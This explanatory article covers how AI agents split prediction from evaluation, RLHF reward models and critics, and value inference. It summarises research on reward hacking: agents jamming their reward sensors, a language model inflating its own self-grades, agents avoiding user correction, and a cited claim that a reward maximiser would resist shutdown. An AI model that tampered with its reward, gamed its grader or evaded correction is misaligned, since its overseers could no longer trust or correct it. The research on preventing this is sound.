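# When an AI agent's predictions and its judgements of value disagree

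## What does it mean to predict with one model and evaluate with another?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Many agents have separately learned components, one that predicts what will happen and another that judges how good it would be. For example, a robot may use a learned simulator to plan and a network fitted to human ratings to score its plans. Chatbots are trained in a related way, with one network writing answers and another grading them. The components usually learn from different data, so they can disagree. These disagreements matter to engineers because they can cause errors. They also matter in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because the judging component often stands in for a person.

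In an automated taxi, for example, the *policy*, or actor, chooses actions such as turning left, braking or taking the ring road. The *world model* predicts what follows from an action, for instance that taking the ring road at five o'clock means twenty minutes of standing traffic. The *reward* is a number the taxi receives at each step, representing how well that step went. Nobody can write a formula for a pleasant ride, so the operator might show passengers pairs of recorded rides, ask which they would rather have taken, and fit a network, called a *reward model*, that scores rides in line with their answers. Fitting it is a case of *value inference*, which means working out what someone wants from evidence such as their choices, ratings or rewards.

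The *value function*, or critic, estimates the total future reward that this particular policy will collect from a given situation. Reward and value often differ. A taxi speeding down an empty road towards a closed bridge collects good reward now, but its situation has low value. The total normally gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step further off counts for 90% of its size, and a reward two steps further off counts for 81%.

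| Component | What it learns from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Examples of good behaviour, then rewards | An action, or a probability for each action |
| World model | Recordings of situations, actions and what followed | A predicted next situation, sometimes with a predicted reward |
| Reward model | Human comparisons of outputs or clips | A score for an output or a step |
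| Value function (critic) | Rewards that came in while the policy acted | Expected total future reward from here |

### Three common pairings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pairs a policy with a reward model. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compares short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns a reward function from the comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps that became the standard procedure. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers to sample prompts. They then collect human comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning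 makes high-scoring answers more likely. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning applies to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Appending the token gives the next situation with certainty, so nearly all such training uses no separate world model. But the policy began as a predictor, since pretraining consists of guessing the next token of existing text. Yang and colleagues suggest that one can regard the pretrained model as an implicit world model of language, on top of which reinforcement learning builds a policy.

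The reward model learns from pairs. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the usual form, which goes back to a 1952 model of comparisons by Bradley and Terry. For a prompt $c$ and two answers $o$ and $o'$, the probability that a person prefers $o$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(o \succ o' \mid c) = \sigma\big(R(c,o) - R(c,o')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

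Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all the comparisons. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person does so and 1.31 if not, and in the second case training sharply lowers the first score relative to the second. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the data equally well, so a reward model's score has no natural zero.

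The standard objective for the last step is the reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[R(c,o)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the first step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The divergence splits into a sum over tokens, so a training program can charge the penalty token by token even though the score arrives only at the end. The penalty is there because the reward model is, in the words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), "at best a proxy objective". A policy that drifts far enough writes text unlike anything the annotators compared, and the scores there mean little. (Direct preference optimisation, a later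 method, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

In RLHF, reward models generally score only complete answers, so a score of 5 for a 400-token answer doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. The actor-critic loop addresses this with a critic that estimates the final score at every point in the answer. Suppose the critic's estimate is 3 halfway through an answer that ends up scoring 5. The second half went better than expected by 2, an amount known as the advantage. Training makes the tokens in that half more likely and moves the critic's midway estimate up towards 5. If the answer had scored 1, training would have made those tokens less likely and moved the estimate down. Each update slightly changes how the actor writes, so the critic's estimates have to be adjusted to match. The critic is therefore both a judge and a predictor, because it evaluates a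 partial answer by forecasting what the reward model will output if the current policy completes it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind the 2022 recipe, works this way. It is no longer the default for language models. According to Yang and colleagues, most developers now drop the critic, which is typically a second full-sized language model and doubles the memory needed. Methods such as GRPO instead sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's score with the group's average. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model too. Critics still seem to help with long chains of reasoning, where a single score at the end gives little information about any one step.

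The third pairing, a world model with a learned preference model, shows the split at its cleanest. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, built such an agent for a car-racing game:

1. They trained a world model on recorded drives that contained no rewards. One network compresses each image into a short code, and another predicts the next code from the current one, the action and a memory of what came before.
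2. A person drove for a few minutes inside this learned simulator, going off the road on purpose now and then.
3. The person compared pairs of clips from those imaginary drives and also gave a reason, such as "this car hit the grass". These answers trained a reward model.
4. On the track, a planner generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the world model, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. The car carries out the first few actions, and then the planner starts over.

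The reasons for preferences affect the pairwise loss through the labels. An ordinary preference might have a label of 0.75, for which the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.1. A preference based on safety might have a label of 1, which keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as training runs. In an earlier system, described in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the user had to label every step of an imagined drive. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) reduced this work to comparing whole trajectories.

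The racing agent's world model learned without ever receiving a reward, and its reward model learned only from clips that the world model had generated. Neither model could have replaced the other. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates why with two imagined paths through a maze to the same goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three but passes through a wall. A person asked which path is better at the task may well choose the short one, but the same person will choose the long one when asked which is more realistic. Both answers are pairwise comparisons, and the same loss can learn from either, but answers about which path is better train an evaluator, while answers about which is more realistic train a predictor.

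### Why engineers split the work

One practical reason to separate prediction from evaluation is that recordings of what happened are often plentiful, while human judgements cost money. Using those judgements to teach a model physics would be wasteful. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from comparisons alone, they needed around a million labels to match what a thousand recorded transitions taught. A separate reward model can also be reused. Reddy and colleagues model the user's reward rather than the user's behaviour because a reward model is compact and carries over to new environments. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the split as one between learning "what to achieve" and learning how to achieve it, and point out that engineers can later plug a more capable agent into the same set-up. Their most important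 argument for safety is that engineers can examine an objective held in its own component. When the agent misbehaves, engineers can ask whether the objective was wrong or the policy failed to pursue it. This helps only as far as someone can understand the reward model, which is itself a neural network.

### When a division of labour becomes a disagreement

Two components can output different things without disagreeing, because a disagreement needs some common ground. "The ring road takes twenty minutes" and "that ride scores 3" answer different questions, so both can be right.

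The simplest kind of disagreement is when the two models give different numbers for the same quantity. For example, the taxi's critic might value the rest of the trip at 7, while the rewards predicted by rolling the world model forward add up to less. This doesn't always affect what the taxi does, because a critic that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks the same option first.

Components may also rank the same actions differently, even if their numbers aren't comparable. Subtracting a reward model's score from a policy's probability makes no sense, but we can check whether both rank the same answer first. They may not, even after perfect training. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid c)\, e^{R(c,o)/\beta}$. Suppose the frozen copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, gives answer A a probability of 90%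 and answer B 10%, the reward model scores them 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy still picks A 77% of the time, although the reward model scores B higher, because the KL penalty outweighs the one-point difference in score.

Incompatible assumptions are the hardest to notice, because the outputs may match for a long time. Suppose a passenger always asks for the coast road. A reward model that assumes choices reveal wishes will score the coast road highly. A predictor of the passenger's requests may instead have learned that this passenger has never heard of the new tunnel. Both point to the coast road tomorrow, but they will disagree once somebody mentions the tunnel. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a mismatch of this sort inside ordinary RLHF. The usual reward model assigns one fixed score to each answer, averaged over all annotators, although annotators differ, and the result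 may match no single person's preferences. A component that predicts how one particular user will react makes a different assumption about who is judging.

### The Bellman equation and a gap of 2.4

For a world model and a value function there is an exact test of agreement. The value of a situation $s$ should equal the expected next reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the situation $s'$ that follows:

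$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the expectation is over the policy's choice of action and the world's response. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls a learned model and value function self-consistent when they jointly satisfy this equation. The true model and true values satisfy it by definition, but learned ones need not. If the model and value function are learned independently, they may become consistent only in the limit of infinite training.

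Suppose the taxi is at a junction. The world model predicts a reward of 1 for the next stretch, followed by a situation worth 4. With a discount of 0.9, this puts the junction's value at 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The value function, applied directly to the junction, gives 7. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of gap, here 2.4, model-value inconsistency. The general version rolls the model forward by zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, computes a value each time, and uses the spread of these values as a sign of what the agent does not know.

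A correct world model and correct values for the same policy would leave no gap at the junction, so the gap of 2.4 suggests an error, but several different errors could produce it. The junction may really be worth 4.6, in which case the value function's estimate of 7 is too high. Or it may be worth 7 and the world model has the reward wrong, because the next stretch will actually yield 3.4. The world model could also have the reward right but the destination wrong, if the taxi will actually reach a place worth about 6.7. Or the world model and the 7 could both be correct, and the value function's figure of 4 for the destination is too low. It is also possible that neither number is wrong. A value function describes one policy, and if the look-ahead assumes a different way of driving, the two numbers measure different things.

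Agreement between the two estimates proves little either. A model that predicts zero reward everywhere and a value function that outputs zero everywhere satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly, so Farquhar and colleagues keep training both on real experience while they push them to agree. In small, randomly generated decision problems, learning sped up when they held the look-ahead figure fixed and moved the direct estimate towards it (the 7 towards the 4.6, in the taxi's case), while also letting the model's predicted transitions adjust. Fixing the direct estimate and changing the world model to fit it did harm, and adjusting both sides at once did not help. The look-ahead figure was probably the better guide on average in those problems, but finding out which estimate is closer at a particular junction requires driving on and recording the actual reward.

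## What if an agent expects a reward that its beliefs about value do not support?

Recording the actual reward can settle a disagreement between two estimates only if the recording is accurate. An agent that receives its reward through a sensor may learn that interfering with the sensor yields more reward than doing the task. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and forgot to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) classes it as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent changes the measurement itself, instead of exploiting a poor measure of the goal as most reward hacking does.

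Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent has an action that always sets its reward reading to 1, and working on the task yields at most 0.8 per step. Africa and Ting prove that tampering with the reading is then worth at least 0.2 more than working, whatever the discount factor. They also trained two small language models to answer questions and grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. On summarisation, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an external score as the reward, the same model's summaries reached a quality of about 0.20.

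Simpler agents fail in similar ways. In two set-ups in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), all 20 training runs solved the task when the agent could not tamper. When it could, one run solved the task in the first set-up and none did in the second. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that the number of successful runs fell from 20 to 4 after an action that resets the signal was added. Late in training, those agents used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent acting at random would. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents tampering as the rational policy for a capable reward maximiser and adds that such an agent would have reason to stop people from switching it off.

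### Two sets of beliefs about one reward

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes catching tampering by comparing two of the agent's own beliefs. In value reinforcement learning, the agent uses rewards as evidence about which states of the world are good and tries to bring those states about. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. An evaluator, such as a chess referee, looks at the state and issues a reward equal to the state's true utility, a number that measures how good it is. The agent sees this reward only through a sensor, whose reading $r$ differs from the issued reward if the action altered the sensor.

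The agent's predictions, $B$, include the probability $B(s \mid a)$ that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and the probability $B(r \mid s)$ that the sensor reads $r$ in that state. Its beliefs about value, $C$, give each candidate utility function $u$ a probability $C(u)$ of being the true one. These beliefs also imply a forecast of the reward, $C(r \mid s)$, which is the total probability of all the candidates that value state $s$ at exactly $r$.

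While the sensor works, the two forecasts should match, because the reading is the true utility. They differ when the sensor is stuck. If an action jams the sensor at 1, a good predictor will put $B(1 \mid s)$ at 100%, but $C(1 \mid s)$ does not change, because jamming a sensor gives no reason to think that the state is any better.

Having these two sets of beliefs doesn't by itself prevent wireheading. The agent values an action by imagining each possible reading, updating $C$ on it by Bayes' rule, and valuing the state by the updated beliefs:

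$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

After the agent updates on a reading $r$, the only remaining candidates are those that value the state at $r$. The updated value of the state is therefore always $r$, so the formula reduces to the expected reading. An agent that maximises this without restriction behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

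### A lost game worth 1

Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that can steer towards a neutral position or a lost one, and can set its own sensor as it likes. There are two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one assigns −1 to losing, and $C$ gives it a probability of 2/3. The other has a probability of 1/3 and assigns 1 to losing (perhaps the opponent is a child whom the agent should let win).

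The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and jams the sensor at 1. A reading of 1 in a lost position rules out the first candidate, which would have produced −1, so the agent becomes certain of the second. It has fabricated evidence that losing was the goal, since the second candidate assigns 1 to the lost position and 0 to the neutral one. This works only in a position to which some candidate assigns 1. In the neutral position, a reading of 1 would contradict both candidates and leave the formula undefined.

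Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions. An action qualifies if, in every state it might lead to, the two forecasts agree on every possible reading:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for all } r$$

| Action | Reading forecast by $B$ | Reading forecast by $C$ | Unrestricted value | Restricted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
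| Neutral position, working sensor | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, working sensor | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | Not allowed |

The restricted agent values losing at −1/3 and the neutral position at 0, so it stops trying to lose.

The proof that this works in general takes two steps. The first is to average the updated belief in a candidate $u$ over all the readings the agent expects. Bayes' rule puts $C(r \mid s)$ in the denominator, and for a consistency-preserving action it cancels against $B(r \mid s)$:

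$$C(u) \sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(r \mid s,u) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

On average, then, the agent expects to end up with the beliefs it already has. Substituting this into the value formula gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reading $r$ no longer appears, so a higher reading can't make an action look better. The agent still learns, because losing with a working sensor would make it certain of one candidate or the other, but it can't choose in advance which one. One advantage of the scheme is that engineers only need to query $B$ and $C$. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the tampered states inside a neural network.

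Everitt and Hutter say that two kinds of tampering, a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1, also pass the test in the chess example. By their definition, this is true only in the neutral position, where both sensors show the expected 0. In the lost position, the stuck sensor makes a reading of 0 certain under $B$, but that reading is impossible under $C$. The swapped sensor shows 1 with probability 2/3 under $B$, compared with 1/3 under $C$. It would pass in the lost position if the two candidates were equally likely. The error doesn't change which move is best.

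### Conservation of expected ethics

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) introduced the condition that expected future beliefs about value should equal present ones, under the name *conservation of expected ethics*. Armstrong imagines an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is right. If it judges its later actions by its present, divided values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judges them by the values it will hold when it acts, asking is worth 2, so it asks.

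The fix fails if the agent can guess that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then commit it to a single cake, worth 1, whereas if it stays uncertain it can choose three deaths, worth 1.5. So the agent avoids the question. Conservation of expected ethics rules this out by requiring an agent that can predict its future values to hold them now.

Armstrong also found that an agent can have a reason to avoid learning what is valuable even when its beliefs about value stay the same on average. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to hear that the right option is the harder one. Its belief in each option stays at 50% on average, but hearing the answer cuts its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it still has a reason not to ask. Armstrong therefore proposed a stronger condition, that expected beliefs about value stay fixed given any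 fact. Everitt and Hutter's test includes part of this condition, since it applies separately to each state an action might produce.

### How much the guarantee depends on its assumptions

Everitt and Hutter tried the method on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors: one that worked, one that flipped the sign, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could move directly to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out $C$ from $B$ using two states known to have working sensors, and under most settings it was permitted to move only to states with working sensors. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it couldn't test how well the method works with imperfect beliefs, because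 Everitt and Hutter built $B$ by hand to be consistent with some $C$.

The method depends most on the assumption that $B$ and $C$ are consistent in untampered states, but learned models rarely agree exactly. If the chance of a −1 is 66% under $B$ and 67% under $C$, losing with a working sensor fails the test, and an agent with slightly inaccurate models might have no permitted actions at all. A tolerance for small differences would help, but it would also let the agent gain from tampering. An action's unrestricted value is the expected reading, so tampering can gain as much as the tolerance lets the average reading rise. In the chess example, a tolerance of five percentage points allows a gain of 0.1. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much inconsistency the method can tolerate. They also ask whether the test could hold on average over states, because it currently rules out an action if there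 is even a one-in-a-million chance of a broken sensor.

A mismatch may also arise without any tampering. Suppose $B$ has learned from hundreds of recorded games that the referee nearly always punishes a loss, while $C$ still gives this a probability of 2/3. The sensor works perfectly, but the test forbids losing, and for the same reason it could forbid a good opening for which $B$ has learned to predict a reward. Such mismatches would be common in systems whose predictor and evaluator learn from different data. Training $C$ on the same rewards would remove the mismatch, but tampered rewards would then affect $C$ as well.

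The opposite error is to allow tampering that happens to match $C$. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) describes an agent that learns its values by asking people. The agent could build a robot that rewires those people to give random answers, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to give the opposite ones. Both can leave the expected answer unchanged. Everitt and Hutter reply that tampering takes effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it won't do it. This reply is reasonable for a chess agent and its sensor, but weaker if the tampering is a side effect of something else the agent wants. An agent with a swapped sensor would also learn the wrong lesson from every game, because it treats each reading as accurate.

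Everitt and Hutter also acknowledge that some candidate utility functions might value the sensor's reading itself. Such a candidate fits every reading, tampered or not, so no evidence can count against it. If $C$ gives it enough weight, the agent will tamper with the sensor because it believes high readings are good.

### When an agent can choose what it will learn

The theorem covers a single action and a single reward. An agent that acts many times can first influence what it learns to value and then act on the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's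 actions can't alter, so learning consists of discovering those facts.

In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If both parents are sure to give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it is, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The unrestricted chess agent rigged its learning in the same way when it raised the probability of the second candidate from 1/3 to 1.

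Rigging can make an agent worse off by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 point more whether the right career was banker or doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy is certain to sacrifice reward. Unriggable processes never lead to this.

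An unriggable learning process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can choose to have the reward reversed. Either way, the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would forbid this, because the reversal changes which side the agent learns to favour if the coin lands heads.

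Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right reward by a counterfactual. An agent told to "maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" has a reason to write the reward itself. It has nothing to gain by interfering if it is told instead to "maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never switched you on". The researchers compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one in a small grid where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The scores below measure both agents against what the mother would say if asked, which was the counterfactual agent's standard.

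| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its actual score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

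In the first row, the agent wastes a trip to hear an answer it could already predict, and in the second, it avoids an answer it would not like. The 2.45 in the third row partly reflects the arbitrary choice of the mother as the standard. The larger, practical difficulty is that engineers usually want to be able to make corrections, but Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable.

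### Tampering over many steps

Later work on agents that act over many steps mostly looks for ways to remove the incentive without comparing $B$ and $C$. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. The agent can get this corrected by visiting the user, but it can also alter the reward function directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both objects rewarding and collects both.

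The agent could instead score its plans with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. If it anticipates that a correction would change its future behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function would govern all its future actions, it neither avoids the user nor tampers, and ends up collecting diamonds. In a third design, used in value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function and goes to the user at once. But it needs a correct account of how feedback relates to what the user wants, which it can't learn from data because it never observes the true rewards.

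Everitt and colleagues treat a tampered sensor as a separate problem, since an unaltered reward function can still receive false input. They suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. A taxi that can make its GPS show the destination would still believe it was elsewhere. The reward function then depends on reading the predictor's internal state correctly. All these designs assume that the user wants one fixed thing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption and models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI's influence.

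*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the practical method most similar to the consistency test. The agent compares each reward it receives with the reward its learned reward model predicts. If the two roughly agree, it learns from the experience as usual. Otherwise, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both using its current reward model and value function. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

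Checking surprising rewards helps with the innocent mismatches that the consistency test would reject. In a box-moving game with a button that gives a spurious 5 points, an agent that discarded every surprising reward also lost useful information and never reached the best performance, while the agent that checked them did. Across seven tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Freezing the initial reward model did about as well in five of the seven, which suggests that the check matters mainly when that model contains errors.

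The method needs some early experience free of hacking. Without it, the agent in the box-moving game hacked the reward as readily as an ordinary learner. In a tomato-watering game where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a world model that did not count the bucket as watering the tomatoes. The check also fails to catch a hack if the reward model has already learned to value the wrong thing. They give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect boosts for points instead of following the course. A reward model trained on those points would predict them correctly, so nothing would trigger the check.

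## Does the best predictor of human behaviour reveal what people value?

Checking a surprising reward against learned values helps only if those values are right. One way to learn them is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain how people behave. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) separate two reasons for doing this. An engineer who wants a car to copy an expert driver needs a reward function that reproduces the driving, whether or not the driver cares about the things it rewards. But if the engineer wants an AI system to act on the driver's behalf in new situations, the reward function has to match the driver's actual preferences.

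Suppose Maya tells a friend every morning that she wants to quit smoking, and buys a packet of cigarettes every lunchtime. A good predictor will forecast both. But an assistant trying to help Maya also needs to know whether the purchase is a lapse or reflects what she prefers, and the forecast is the same either way.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed learning from human comparisons, isolates this difficulty by assuming that prediction is already perfect. In the *easy goal inference problem*, a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks that even this version remains wide open, for reasons that we can set out as four premises:

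1. In the long run, people will want AI systems to make better decisions than the best human experts.
2. A perfect model of someone's behaviour includes their mistakes, so a system that follows it can imitate the person but not improve on them.
3. To do better, the system has to divide the behaviour into the values the person is pursuing and the mistakes they make along the way, so that it can keep the values and drop the mistakes.
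4. Predictive accuracy doesn't supply this division, because accounts that divide the same behaviour differently predict it equally well.

The error model, or the set of assumptions about mistakes, is what Christiano calls "the main affair". It therefore determines everything the system will do differently from the person.

Most error models are simple. A common one, *noisy rationality*, assumes that people choose partly at random but are more likely to choose better actions. Christiano accepts that this works for narrow tasks such as driving to a destination, where people are roughly rational, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Human mistakes are systematic, and describing them all may be as hard as describing all of human behaviour. There may also be no right answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do.

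### Five explanations of one smoker

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise the fourth premise. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the person's values into actions and includes any biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer can't help.

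Any reward function can explain any policy $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Here are five of the explanations that fit Maya's behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | What Maya values | How she turns values into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
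| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Does the same things whatever the reward |
| Addicted | Being free of cigarettes | Pursues her goals, but gives in to cravings near a shop |
| Addicted, reversed | Continuing to smoke | Flips her goals to their opposites, then acts as in the addicted explanation |

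Maya's words can't show which explanation is right, because telling a friend that she wants to quit is one more action to explain. If she is fully rational, she values both saying it and buying the cigarettes. An assistant that accepted this explanation would hand her a packet at noon. An assistant that accepted the anti-rational explanation would count everything she does as bad, so it would take away both her cigarettes and her lunch. If she is indifferent, the assistant has no reason to do anything.

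Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that choosing the shortest doesn't help. Any program that explains Maya can also generate her policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines can then turn the policy into the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation, so all three are nearly as short as the shortest possible explanation. The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs than the addicted one. These results hold for any programming language that can express such steps briefly, though a language could be designed to make any chosen explanation one character long.

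Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible explanation, here that the person is addicted, is considerably longer than the simplest one, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The claim about length is a conjecture, though a plausible one. Even without it, the reversed explanation shows that we can't tell a value from its opposite by simplicity alone.

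Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If two reward functions make the same actions optimal in one environment, watching an optimal person in other environments can distinguish them. Neither fact helps when the person's rationality is unknown. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an agent does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

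### Where the division might come from

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or planning that observation can't establish. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. For Maya, one might be that what people tell their friends is better evidence of their values than what they do next to a cigarette counter. This would rule out the reversed explanation, but it would fail for someone who tells friends what they want to hear. Engineers would need to choose such assumptions openly, and people could reasonably object to them.

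Another reply is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes several attempts. Learning people's false beliefs about how a system moves made the inferred rewards more accurate, but researchers who tried to learn biases in general from demonstrations on similar tasks concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Mindermann and Armstrong mention a promising method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an irrational agent. That starting point favours explanations in which people mostly pursue what they value, which seems a reasonable assumption but doesn't come from the data.

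A third reply is to look beyond behaviour. People have desires that they never act on or mention, and brain data might reveal some of them. It could also rule out some planners, such as one that ignores rewards. But someone would still have to decide which processes in Maya's brain are her values and which are her cravings.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the idea that people's choices may be a better guide to their values when they have thought for longer, consulted experts or tried out the options. If so, a good predictor would still be useful, because it could forecast what Maya would choose after a month of careful thought. The normative assumption would then be that reflection reveals values, which is easier to accept than an assumption about every bias. Steinhardt and Evans caution that it is still hard to turn this idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

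Another option might be to ask a system only to avoid disasters. It may not then need to know whether Maya would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. Correcting for a few human limitations, such as failing to foresee an action's consequences, might be enough. This wouldn't solve Christiano's problem, but it might make a solution less urgent.

### Good predictions from wrong assumptions

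Few systems have anything close to a full account of what a person would do in every situation. Most have a limited record of the person's behaviour and a model of the person that is wrong somewhere. Steinhardt and Evans describe how such a model can predict behaviour well and still get the person's values wrong.

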